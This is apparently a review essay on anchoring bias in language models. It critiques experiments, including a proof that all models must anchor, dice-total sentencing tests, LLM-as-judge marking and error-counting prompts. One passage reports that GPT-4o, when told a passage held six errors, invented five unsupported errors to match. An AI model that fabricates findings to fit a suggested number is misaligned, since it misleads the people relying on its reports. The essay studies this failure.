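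An expert's opinion is an informative anchor, and a model without better information has good reason to follow it. That reason no longer applies once the user has told the model to ignore the opinion, so the failure of this instruction counts in favour of a persistent bias. It does not show that irrelevant numbers have the same effect. Most of the anchors that Lou and Sun used were informative, and they found no significant effect where the first hint was irrelevant. Aksoy (2025), in *Review of: "Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models"*, also objected that the experiment included only GPT models, so its conclusions apply largely to those models. The newest of the three models tested dates from May 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

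Huang and colleagues tried remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with much the same outcome. Telling the models to read the question carefully and think cautiously slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 34.7 to 36.8 per cent in Llama and from 40 to 43 per cent in Qwen. Asking them to rethink their answers raised it to 38.4 and 48 per cent. Fine-tuning hardly changed the share.

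Adding helpful background facts to the prompt did not reduce anchoring either. For a question about plastic waste in British homes, for example, the prompt added that the country has about 27.8 million households. The share of anchored questions rose to 50.5 per cent in Llama and stayed at 40 per cent in Qwen. The added facts did not contain the answer and often introduced another number, so they are quite different from reference data that settles the question.

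The instruction to think cautiously doesn't mention the anchor, however, so it is a poor test of whether a model can disregard one. A more specific prompt told the model to work out its own criteria before accepting any number it had been given, and then to answer again. With this prompt, the share of anchored two-step questions fell from 38.3 to 19 per cent in Llama and from 43.3 to 34.5 per cent in Qwen. But in Qwen more priming questions counted as anchored, so the total barely changed. These results support the claim that vague advice failed in two small models from 2024, but not the broader claim that no instruction can work.

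### A dice total and a shoplifting sentence

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, with a number that was clearly not evidence. Jev receives a situation and a set of options. Instead of text, it returns a probability for each option, which other software can use directly. The experiment adapted a well-known 2006 study in which Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals throw dice before choosing a sentence in a criminal case. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9.

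Each prompt gave the total of two dice and then described the same shoplifting case. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, and Imperatrice and colleagues took the probability-weighted average of the options. They collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12. The average sentence was 6.248 months after a total of 3 and 6.550 after a total of 9, a difference of 0.302 months, or about nine days. The difference between totals of 2 and 12 was 0.473 months.

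For people, a gap of 2.53 months between anchors of 3 and 9 gives an anchoring index of 0.42. Jev's index is 0.05, so the irrelevant number had about an eighth of the effect it had on people. The effect was also uneven, as the average sentence fell when the total rose from 2 to 4 and generally increased only from 5 onwards.

The 95 per cent margin around the 0.302 months is narrow, from 0.287 to 0.318, but it describes repeated responses to one case in one wording. Imperatrice and colleagues tested altered versions of their other bias tasks but not of this one, and the alterations often changed the result. On a problem about whether two things together can be more likely than one of them alone, Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original wording and wrong in all 500 to a modified one. TypeSafe also warns against reading exact values off Jev's scale, and a shift of nine days is small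 enough for that to matter.

Jev spread its probability widely across the sentences. Its confidence score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the probabilities are widely spread, never averaged more than 0.176 and fell to 0.008 after a total of 12. When probabilities are this spread out, a slight influence can shift the average. An experimenter who recorded only the sentence Jev rated most probable might have missed the effect, but the shift can still matter if software acts on the probabilities. For example, if the software approves a request only when the probability is above 80 per cent, a drop from 83 to 77 per cent means the request is no longer approved.

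### The argument that anchoring is unavoidable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) try to prove from the design of language models that every model must anchor. Experiments can only show that many do. Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the model assigns weights to the tokens it can use and combines their information according to those weights. A restriction called causal masking lets it use earlier tokens but not later ones.

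According to Wu and colleagues, this gives early information a lasting advantage. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model spreads its attention at each token evenly over that token and the ones before it. In each layer, the first token receives a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, while the last receives only 1/4. The model therefore builds its representation of a question partly from any anchor that precedes the question. On this account, that representation already reflects the anchor by the time the model answers.

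Their theorem about anchoring rests on two assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one of them is positive on average between some token and an earlier one.
- No token can draw on later tokens.

A third assumption, that the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens, is needed only for their separate theorem about the advantage of early information. From the first two they derive

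I(answer; anchor | question) ≥ *L* × *A* × *H* > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observer who knows the question can learn about the answer from the anchor. It is zero if the answer doesn't depend on the anchor. On the right, *L* is the number of layers, *A* the average attention to the anchor, and *H* the minimum amount of information in what attention passes on. The proof splits the model's internal state at the question into a part that would exist without the anchor and a part that attention brings in from the anchor. Since the second part is not zero, Wu and colleagues conclude that the answer must contain some information about the anchor.

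Ordinary transformers meet both assumptions, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Information that reaches an internal state need not reach the output, because later layers can discard it or cancel it out. A transformer whose last layer always produces "100" satisfies both assumptions, but its answer does not depend on the anchor, which refutes the theorem as stated. A more useful model could learn to ignore the anchor only when it is irrelevant.

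The numerical bound also fails. With 32 layers, an average attention of 0.05 and 2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), Wu and colleagues get a minimum of 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats, which they describe as a rough estimate of magnitude. But in most of these experiments, the experimenter chooses at random between one high and one low anchor. The anchor then contains only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and an answer cannot reveal more than that about it. A true minimum of 3.2 nats would require at least 25 different anchors.

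Even a correct proof of this kind would not establish anchoring. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as an average estimate that rises with an irrelevant anchor, but their theorem concerns any dependence on the anchor. Suppose a model always answers 100 after a low anchor, and after a high one answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. The mutual information between anchor and answer is positive, but the average estimate is 100 in both cases. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a model with an irrelevant number in view will usually give slightly different output probabilities because of it, unless training has taught it to cancel the influence completely. That claim is plausible, but it does not show whether the difference is large enough to change an answer.

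Models that write a reasoning trace still satisfy both assumptions, since they too generate text from left to right. But they can restate the question after the anchor, work out an answer from other information, check it and revise it. These steps come after both the anchor and the question, so the model can take both into account and correct for the anchor, though it isn't guaranteed to, because the anchor stays in the context throughout. If a system starts again with a fresh prompt without the number, the theorem doesn't apply to the second attempt, because it assumes an anchor in the prompt, unless notes from the first attempt carry the number over.

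Wu and colleagues also prove a result about the computation needed to remove order effects, and they cite it as a reason why exact correction is impractical. Averaging over every possible order of *n* items makes an answer fully independent of their order, but for eight sentences this means 40,320 runs of the model. A random sample of orders gives an approximation with far fewer runs. Neither method would remove anchoring, since the anchor is present in every order, whereas deleting the anchor takes a single run.

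Their experiment covered twelve models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, with 200 trials each on questions adapted from Jacowitz and Kahneman. The anchor appeared in one of eight positions in an eight-sentence text. Reported anchoring rates ranged from 38.4 per cent for Mistral-Large to 51.2 per cent for Llama-3-70B. An exponential curve described how anchoring changed with position better than a straight line, explaining 89 per cent of the variation compared with 74 per cent. This supports the claim that position matters, but the exponential shape comes from an extra assumption about how attention fades with distance, not from the theorem.

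Wu and colleagues also used the curve to predict how much an anchor's position should affect people. They predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and observed 0.52 in 289 participants. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the size of the predicted effect comes almost entirely from a scaling constant of roughly 7 to 11, which they set from earlier research on human anchoring. The part of the formula that comes from language models is only about 0.05.

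Finding anchoring in twelve models doesn't show that it is necessary, because a single model that doesn't anchor would be a counterexample. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0.000 on general-knowledge questions. Its typical answer did not move, though its output probabilities may have shifted a little.

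## The view that models rely on an anchor only when they lack knowledge

The median index of zero for gpt-oss-120b is hard to reconcile with the view that models must anchor, but it has a simple explanation if anchoring depends on a model's knowledge. On this rival view, a model gives the correct answer when that answer is available to it, whatever number came before, and relies on the anchor only when it has no knowledge of the quantity. The anchor is then the only number in the prompt, so using it may be the most sensible response.

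Strack and Mussweiler's remark about the length of the Mississippi suggested that anchoring appears mainly when the value is unknown. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) made the same point when testing a language model, reasoning that anyone who knows the value will simply say it. Yet its experiment gave an early sign that lack of knowledge does not always lead to anchoring. The model had to estimate the length of strings of 40 to 60 characters after a small anchor between 10 and 29 or a large one between 71 and 90. Models of that time counted characters poorly, but the large anchors did not raise the estimates. In two of the four versions of the task, the estimates were lower after large anchors than after small ones.

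This view can explain much of the evidence for a persistent bias. Huang and colleagues found anchoring in every model they tested, but annotators had chosen the questions because the models could not answer them from memory. The view would also explain why larger and newer models, which know more, anchor less. If the view is right, promising a model a reward should affect anchoring only if it leads the model to work something out, because the promise gives it no new knowledge. Correct data in the prompt should end the anchoring altogether.

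### How much weight an anchor deserves

To decide whether following an anchor is a mistake, we need a standard for how far a rational person would move. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, provides one. Suppose someone's own estimate of a quantity is 100, and they then see an informative anchor of 150. Both numbers are uncertain, and a standard deviation describes how uncertain each one is. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

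combined estimate = own estimate + *w* × (anchor − own estimate)

*w* = own variance ÷ (own variance + anchor variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the person's own estimate has a standard deviation of 20 and the anchor has one of 40, then *w* is 400 ÷ (400 + 1,600) = 0.2, and the combined estimate is 110. If the person knows much less, and their own standard deviation is 200, then *w* is 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 1,600) = 0.96, and the combined estimate is about 148. That person ends up almost at the anchor and has made no mistake.

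The weight *w* is also the anchoring index that such a person would show. With anchors of 50 and 150, the better-informed person would answer 90 and 110, an index of 0.2. The less-informed person would answer about 52 and 148, an index of 0.96. An index near 1 can therefore be rational. An index of 0.5, close to what people typically show, would be right for someone who trusts the anchor as much as their own estimate.

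A person or model should give no weight to a number they know is random, even if they have no idea of the answer. Someone whose own estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of 200, should still say 100 after a random-number generator produces 150. The students in Nairobi made the error of copying such a number when given anchors derived from their own birth years.

This standard separates cases that an anchoring index alone treats the same. An uncertain model should move its estimate towards a seller's opening price or an expert's opinion, and a very uncertain one should move it most of the way. Any consistent movement towards a dice total or a slot machine's number is a bias. The numbers in two-step comparison questions fall between these two kinds of anchor.

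People rarely mention a slot machine's number before asking about pelicans unless it matters, so a model might reasonably suspect that the number is a hint. But this suspicion can justify only a small effect. If the uninformed person in the example thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the "random" number is an informative anchor, their estimate should be roughly 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 148, or about 105, which gives an index of about 0.1.

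### Known facts and invented quantities

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, by Joy Bose, draws the sharpest contrast between knowledge and ignorance. Bose built a benchmark called PsyAgentBench and gave gpt-oss-120b two sets of estimation questions with the same structure. One set asked about general-knowledge quantities, and the other asked about invented commodities, whose values the model could not have learned. Bose also varied whether the prompt presented the questions as a study on anchoring bias or as a routine exercise, and whether it began with a sentence that gave the model a personality.

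On the general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six combinations of announcement and personality, each with 150 to 160 answers. On the invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. The human baseline of about 0.49 lies between the two.

Announcing the study changed little. Without a personality, the index for invented quantities rose from 0.951 to 1.010, and the index for known facts stayed at zero. This helps to rule out that the model was acting out a famous experiment it had read about, because the same model reacted strongly to such an announcement in another of Bose's tests, based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In Asch's experiment, a participant hears several other people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. In Bose's version, gpt-oss-120b went along with the others in 83.3 per cent of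 trials when the prompt named the experiment, but never did so when the prompt presented a routine task. If the model had been performing anchoring in the same way, the announcement should have produced some anchoring on the general-knowledge questions too.

Describing the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others also made little difference, lowering the index for invented quantities only from 0.951 to 0.901. Skepticism has little effect when the model has no other basis for an estimate. In 3 to 4 per cent of cases, though, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. Even for an invented commodity, then, the model seems to have had a rough range of possible sizes, which it used when an anchor was absurd.

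Bose gives equal weight to the reading that this is not a bias, since the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity. The Bayesian standard supports that reading only if the anchor has some bearing on the answer. In that case *w* approaches 1, because the model's uncertainty about an invented commodity is almost unlimited. If the number plainly came from a random-number generator, *w* would be 0, and an index of 0.95 would be a serious error. Bose did not vary where the anchor came from, so the experiment cannot show which reading is correct.

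The view also leaves out partial knowledge, the situation that matters most in practice. A model asked to value a house or predict how long a project will take partly understands the subject. Bose remarks that the model lacks the partial reliance on an anchor that people show when they have partial knowledge, but acknowledges that none of the questions tested partial knowledge. The averages from SynAnchors do not settle whether models rely partially on anchors, because GPT-4o's index of 0.34 could come from moving about a third of the way to the anchor on most questions, or from copying the anchor on some and ignoring it on the rest.

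The anchoring results also come from a single model, gpt-oss-120b. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro that found similarly weak anchoring on factual quantities across eight models, so the result for known facts is probably not specific to this one. However, the median shift could be zero even if almost half of the answers moved towards the anchor.

### Confidence and accuracy

Knowing something usually means being both right and sure, but a language model can be one without the other. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether accuracy or confidence is associated with resistance to an irrelevant number. They used six small open models, with a base, an instruction-tuned and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The distilled models had learned from the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

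The 50 questions came from a dataset of anchoring experiments on people. One asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. In the control version, the prompt contained only the question. In the other two, it began with a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability that each model gave to nine fixed candidate answers, rather than having the models write their own. For Gandhi, the candidates were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79.

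They measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any candidate in the control version. To measure accuracy, they compared the probability-weighted average of the candidates with the true value. They measured susceptibility as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities. It is 0 if the slot machine changes nothing and 1 if all the probability moves to candidates that had none before. A value of 0.1 means a tenth of the probability has moved.

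Owusu and Feldman tested six models on 50 questions with two anchors each, which gave 600 observations. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the distance was 0.037 lower on average (p = 0.001), so about four percentage points less of the probability moved. In a second analysis, which allowed for general differences between models and between questions, the distance was 0.052 lower (p < 0.001). Accuracy had no significant association with the distance once they controlled for confidence (p = 0.48 and 0.74). The main results held when they expanded the set to 99 questions. The link with confidence was stronger after post-training than in the base models.

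Models that were confidently wrong therefore resisted the slot machine about as well as models that were confidently right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* adds that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This changes the view, because a firm answer protects a model whether or not the answer is true.

We would expect this from Bayes' rule. The formula for *w* contains the person's uncertainty but not the correct answer, so someone who is sure of a wrong answer should move as little as someone who is sure of a right one. But a slot machine's number is not evidence, so under the rule it shouldn't move anyone's estimate. It was reasonable that uncertainty made the less confident models easier to move, but they behaved as if the number were weak evidence of Gandhi's age.

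Confidence protects a model from anchoring partly through simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is choosing among nine candidate answers, and a stray number doubles the weight of one of them relative to the rest. If all nine start with equal probability, that candidate rises from 11.1 to 20 per cent, a gain of 8.9 percentage points. If the model instead gives 95 per cent to a different candidate and divides the remainder equally, the same doubling raises the favoured candidate from about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, a gain of only 0.6 points. The stray number has the same influence on the weights in both cases, but its visible effect is about 14 times smaller in the second. A confident model may therefore be no better than an unsure one at disregarding an irrelevant number, and it could become susceptible again as soon as a harder question lowers its confidence.

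Owusu and Feldman suggest a comparison with the resource-rational account of human anchoring, in which people stop adjusting when further thought is not worth the effort. The comparison is loose because their models generated no text before the measurement, so they could not reason for longer about some questions than about others.

The result for accuracy is less secure than the result for confidence. Gandhi died at 78, and the nine candidates average 73. A model that didn't know the answer and gave every candidate the same probability would have an error of only about 6 per cent. The largest possible error on this question is about 18 per cent, for a model that put all its probability on 64. When the candidates are this close together, the measure barely distinguishes a model that knows the answer from one that doesn't, which makes a null result more likely.

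The total variation distance has its own drawback, since it counts movement in any direction. In the instruction-tuned models, only 50 to 64 per cent of the shifts after a low anchor were towards the anchor, which is not much better than chance. The control version also had no extra sentence, so some of the movement may be a reaction to the odd remark about a slot machine rather than to its number. The base models are better evidence of anchoring, since at least 92 per cent of their shifts were towards the anchor.

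Owusu and Feldman also fit a separate regression for each model and report that higher confidence goes with smaller shifts in all six. As described, these regressions can't show this. Each model has only one confidence value per question, and the regressions include a separate term for every question. Those terms account for all differences between questions, which leaves no variation for estimating the effect of confidence. The pooled results do not have this problem.

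### The same number from two sources

Jhang's experiment tests models against the Bayesian standard by attributing the same numbers to either a random-number generator or a reliable source. A reasonable but uncertain model should move its estimate towards a number from the reliable source and ignore a random one, while a model that is swayed by any number should move towards both. Jhang names AnchorBench, a benchmark published by Borjigin and colleagues in 2026, as the closest precedent. AnchorBench also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and it varies how the number enters the prompt.

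Before the main test, Jhang checked how often each model already knew the answers, using 20 estimates made without an anchor on the ten pilot questions. The rule that excluded GPT-6.1 Sol from the planned significance tests also excluded Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang ran at low and high reasoning settings. The table gives the average logarithmic index over the 50 main questions when models gave a single estimate, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

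| Model | Pilot answers known | Number described as random | Same number from a "reliable" source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
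| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 come close to the reasonable pattern. Their estimates did not move noticeably towards a random number, but moved almost halfway towards the same number when the prompt attributed it to a reliable source. This is hard to describe as a fixed tendency to follow any number in the prompt.

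These two models may have shown little anchoring only because they knew most of the answers, which left the random numbers little chance to influence them. If GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80 per cent of the main answers, as in the pilot, ignored the random number on those, and copied it on the other 20 per cent, its average index would have been 0.2, well above the upper limit of 0.09. Under the same assumptions, its index on the questions it could not answer was probably no more than about 0.45, and Sonnet 5.5's no more than about 0.3. These limits are loose and depend on a pilot of ten questions, but they make outright copying unlikely even on questions the models could not answer.

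The same calculation is evidence against the claim that a model ignores the anchor when it knows the answer. If GPT-6.1 Sol had ignored the supposedly reliable source on every question it could answer and copied it on all the others, its index would have been about 0.2. Its actual index was 0.43, with a lower limit of 0.30. For Sonnet 5.5, the index would have been 0.3 but was 0.49, with a lower limit of 0.38. The source therefore probably swayed both models on some questions that they could have answered correctly without it. Deferring to a source may be sensible, because a reference work is often more precise or more recent than a model's memory. Here it made the answers worse, since every high anchor was 50 per cent above the truth and every low one was a third below it.

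Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers moved much less, and at its high setting they hardly moved towards either kind of number. Models that know a similar share of the answers can therefore differ a good deal in how far they follow a source over their own memory, so knowledge alone does not determine how a model treats an anchor.

Qwen3-8B's average of 0.95 for random numbers is weak evidence of near-copying because its interval is so wide. A model that copied every anchor would have an index of 1 on every question, and its interval would be very narrow. An interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 4 between questions. Since the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, an index of 4 means that the estimate after the high anchor was 2.25⁴, or about 26, times the estimate after the low one. The model evidently gave very different answers to some questions from one call to the next, so the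 average reflects a good deal of chance. Taken at face value, the figures would also mean that Qwen3-8B moved towards random numbers and away from reliable ones, which is hard to believe. The low average for gpt-oss-120b is just as uncertain, so it is not evidence that the model is immune to anchoring.

For these two models, the answers that combined five weighted estimates are more informative because they varied less. In those answers, Qwen3-8B's index was 0.60 for the reliable source (0.38 to 0.81) and 0.34 for random numbers (−0.18 to 1.06), so it followed the reliable source but may or may not have followed the random numbers. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.28 for the reliable source (0.13 to 0.43) and 0.20 for random numbers (0.03 to 0.42), and the gap between the two could be as large as 0.32. Still, we would expect this result from a biased model and not from one that is merely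 uninformed. Ignorance can explain why gpt-oss-120b moved towards a reliable source, but not why it also moved towards a number that the prompt had described as random.

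## Anchors placed beside the correct data

The two views differ most clearly on prompts that contain both the correct data and an irrelevant number. The number should still shift the answer if anchoring is a persistent bias, but if anchoring comes only from a lack of knowledge, the data should prevent the shift, as knowledge from memory seems to do for familiar facts.

A prompt may state the correct answer, as when a user asks for last year's revenue and the prompt includes a company report that gives it. It may instead contain only the figures needed to calculate the answer, or the material for a judgment with no single correct answer, such as an essay to mark. An anchor has little room to interfere when the model only has to copy a stated figure. We expect anchors to have more effect on calculations and judgments, because a calculation can go wrong at any step and two good examiners can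 disagree about a mark.

### Answers stated in the prompt

No published experiment seems to put a plainly irrelevant number next to a stated correct figure and measure whether a model's answer moves. The nearest evidence is about words. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave small open models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", preceded by various other sentences. They measured the change in the correct word's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. If nothing else changes, raising a word's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

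In the main example, stating that Germany's capital is Berlin raised the logit for "Berlin" by 4.8, which multiplies its odds by about 120. An irrelevant sentence about computers lowered the logit by 2.3, which divides the odds by about 10. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it only slightly more, by 2.6.

So an irrelevant sentence can weaken an answer the model already knows, even if the sentence suggests no alternative. The effect may not be visible in the output. If a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 99 per cent, cutting the odds to a tenth still leaves a probability of about 91 per cent, and the model will nearly always answer correctly. The figures also suggest that a stated answer has far more influence than a stray remark. If the two effects added up, the odds for "Berlin" would be about 12 times higher with both sentences than with neither. But Kukreja and colleagues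 measured the two effects in separate prompts, and effects inside a model need not add up. Their main experiments also used base models released between 2019 and 2024, which had no post-training.

Multiple-choice tests put the correct answer in the prompt without marking it as correct. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, the options included both the true value and the anchor, an irrelevant number, and the anchor still shifted the choices of Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

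### Answers the model can work out

Current models are very good at some calculations that most people get wrong. Jhang gave models problems much like the cancer question that few students in Nairobi could answer. In a preliminary set of four scenarios, GPT-6.1 Sol's weighted estimates missed the correct probabilities by an average of 0.0001 percentage points, and Sonnet 5.5's by 0.88.

Jhang's problems contained no anchor, though, so they show that the models can do the calculation but not that they would stick to the result if an anchor were present. The same two models were sensitive to context in other tasks. For example, they rated a combined statement more than two percentage points higher, relative to one of its parts, when they judged each statement in a separate call than when they judged them together. Jhang concludes that a model with near-perfect arithmetic can still be biased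 by context.

Work on distracting numbers comes closer to the missing test. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes GSM-IC, a 2023 dataset by Shi and colleagues that adds unnecessary sentences to school arithmetic problems. One such sentence could make models fail problems they had solved without it. GSM-PLUS, a 2024 dataset, adds sentences on the same topic as the problem, and these substantially lowered the performance of even the more advanced models of the time.

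*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) measured how errors increase as irrelevant material is added to a problem. Its benchmark, GSM-DC, builds each problem as a network of quantities, so researchers can vary the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. The error rate rose roughly as a power of the number of distractors, and the exponent was higher for problems with more steps. Quadrupling the distractors would double the error rate if the exponent were 0.5 and quadruple it if the exponent were 1. The distractors led models to choose the wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes.

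*BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school math problems in Bangla, included distractors that each contained one number and fitted naturally into the story. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both changed their reasoning to account for these details and often reached a wrong answer. Larger models are sometimes less affected. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested the Llama-2 models from 2023 and found that irrelevant numbers in complex problems clearly harmed the performance of only the smallest one, which has 7 billion parameters.

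These results count against the claim that correct data always protects a model from irrelevant numbers, but a distracting number can cause errors without anchoring. For example, a problem might ask how many pens are in 12 boxes of 8 and mention that the shop has 3 employees. A model that mistakenly adds the employees answers 99 instead of 96, which is further from 3. If the shop has 300 employees, the same mistake gives 396. The anchoring index for this pair is (396 − 99) ÷ (300 − 3) = 1, the same as for a model that answered 3 and 300. An experimenter has to look at the wrong answers to tell the two errors apart, because a fall in accuracy shows only that the distractor did harm.

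The models in these distractor tests are also well behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The finding that longer solutions are more fragile is more likely to still hold, because each extra step is another chance for an irrelevant number to enter the calculation.

### Counting errors in a passage

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, a July 2026 paper by Dekun Yang, tested six models on 123 four-sentence passages. A human annotator had marked between three and seven language errors in each passage. One prompt asked whether the text had errors. Others asserted that it had "exactly" a certain number of errors and told the model to find them. The stated number was either the true count, two too many or two too few.

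Yang defined a sensitivity index for each passage as

sensitivity = |count with a number in the prompt − count without one| ÷ true count

and averaged it over the passages. In one passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 without a suggested number and 2 when the prompt put the number at 2. Its sensitivity there was 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25.

The highest average sensitivity was 1.93, for GPT-5.4 with the count that was too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.07 with the same prompt, while the two Gemini models never exceeded 0.19 with any number. But this index depends heavily on how badly a model counts without a suggested number. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many on its own, so any number near the truth changed its answer a lot. Even the true count gave it a sensitivity of 1.63, although that change was an improvement.

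Comparing the two false counts avoids this problem. They always differed by four, so dividing the change in the average reported count by four gives an ordinary anchoring index.

| Model | Average miscount without a number | Sensitivity to the low count | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 1.93 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
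| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.8 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

By this measure the four GPT and Claude models all come close to copying the number, and GPT-5.4 is the least affected of them.

The low Gemini values may partly reflect undercounting rather than resistance to the suggested numbers. The passages had about five errors on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported about 2.8 when no number was suggested. The low suggested count averaged 2.9, so a model that always copied it would have given almost the same average as one that ignored it. The high count is a better test because it averaged about 7. Gemini 2.5 Flash still reported only about 2.5 errors, so it clearly did not copy that number. The number may have had no effect, or the model may report few errors whatever the prompt contains. If a model resisted an anchor because it had better information, we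 would want it to reach the right count from the passage, and neither Gemini model did.

The GPT and Claude results don't clearly show anchoring either. Telling a model that there are exactly six errors and asking for them is partly an instruction, and Yang acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions or copying. It is also somewhat unclear how far the correct answer was available, because what counts as an error depends on how strict the reader is. Some of GPT-5.4's extra errors may be faults that the annotator let pass. A model could reasonably take the suggested number as a sign of how strict to be.

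That explanation doesn't cover errors that a model invents. GPT-4o found only one of the four errors in one passage when it wasn't given a number. When told there were six, it repeated that one and added five claims that a check against the text would have shown to be unsupported, including four about spaces that weren't there.

Telling the models the true number of errors did not make them much better at finding the errors. In a follow-up with 83 of the passages, it raised a score for the number of errors by 0.22 on average and a score for the corrections by 0.04. Yang warns against comparing the two scores directly because they use different scales, but the correction score hardly changed for most models.

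### Marks given by an automated judge

Companies use language models as judges to mark text, often written by another model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, published in August 2026 by Ante Kapetanovic and colleagues, tested eight models in this role. Each marked the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. The prompt contained everything needed to mark each text: the task, the text itself and the marking criteria.

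There were three conditions:

- The prompt contained no information about earlier attempts.
- The prompt described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described the text as a revision and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score below 4, which the experimenters had drawn at random.

The full set of details lowered the average mark in seven of the eight models compared with no information, while Llama-3.1-8B's marks hardly changed. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points.

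None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the earlier score. The prompt with the full details differs from the bare prompt in three ways, and it adds both an attempt number and a score to the revision prompt. A judge might mark a fourth attempt more harshly whatever the earlier score was. The random scores were also all below the pass mark, so the drop could be a reaction to an earlier failure. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't show whether a high score would have raised the marks.

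Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a few texts by changing only the earlier score. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average mark fell from 5.00 to 4.36 with the full details, but changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On one summary, the mark rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of about 0.27.

For that summary, they also tried a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The warning brought the anchoring index down to about zero, removing the influence of the score's size. But GPT-4.1 still marked the text an average of 0.46 points lower when the details were there, compared with 0.43 points lower without the warning. An experimenter who looked only at the index would have missed this drop and thought that the warning had worked.

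In a further test, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories according to whether they complied with a policy, and labels already assigned by people served as the correct answers. The model was right 76 per cent of the time without information about earlier attempts and 68 per cent of the time when the prompt included an incorrect earlier label. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without that information, it changed 17 to the incorrect label it was shown. With the warning, accuracy was 74 per cent in both conditions, though the model still changed 7 of 163 correct answers to the incorrect label. The anchors were categories rather than numbers, but a false suggestion still overrode some answers that the model had reached correctly from the same text.

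### Prices beside the cost data

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, came closest to varying an anchor and the correct data together. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The product brief included a unit cost of $12, a target gross margin of at least 50 to 60 per cent and competitors' prices of $40 to $95 for similar shirts. With no suggested price, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended about $64 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini about $57.

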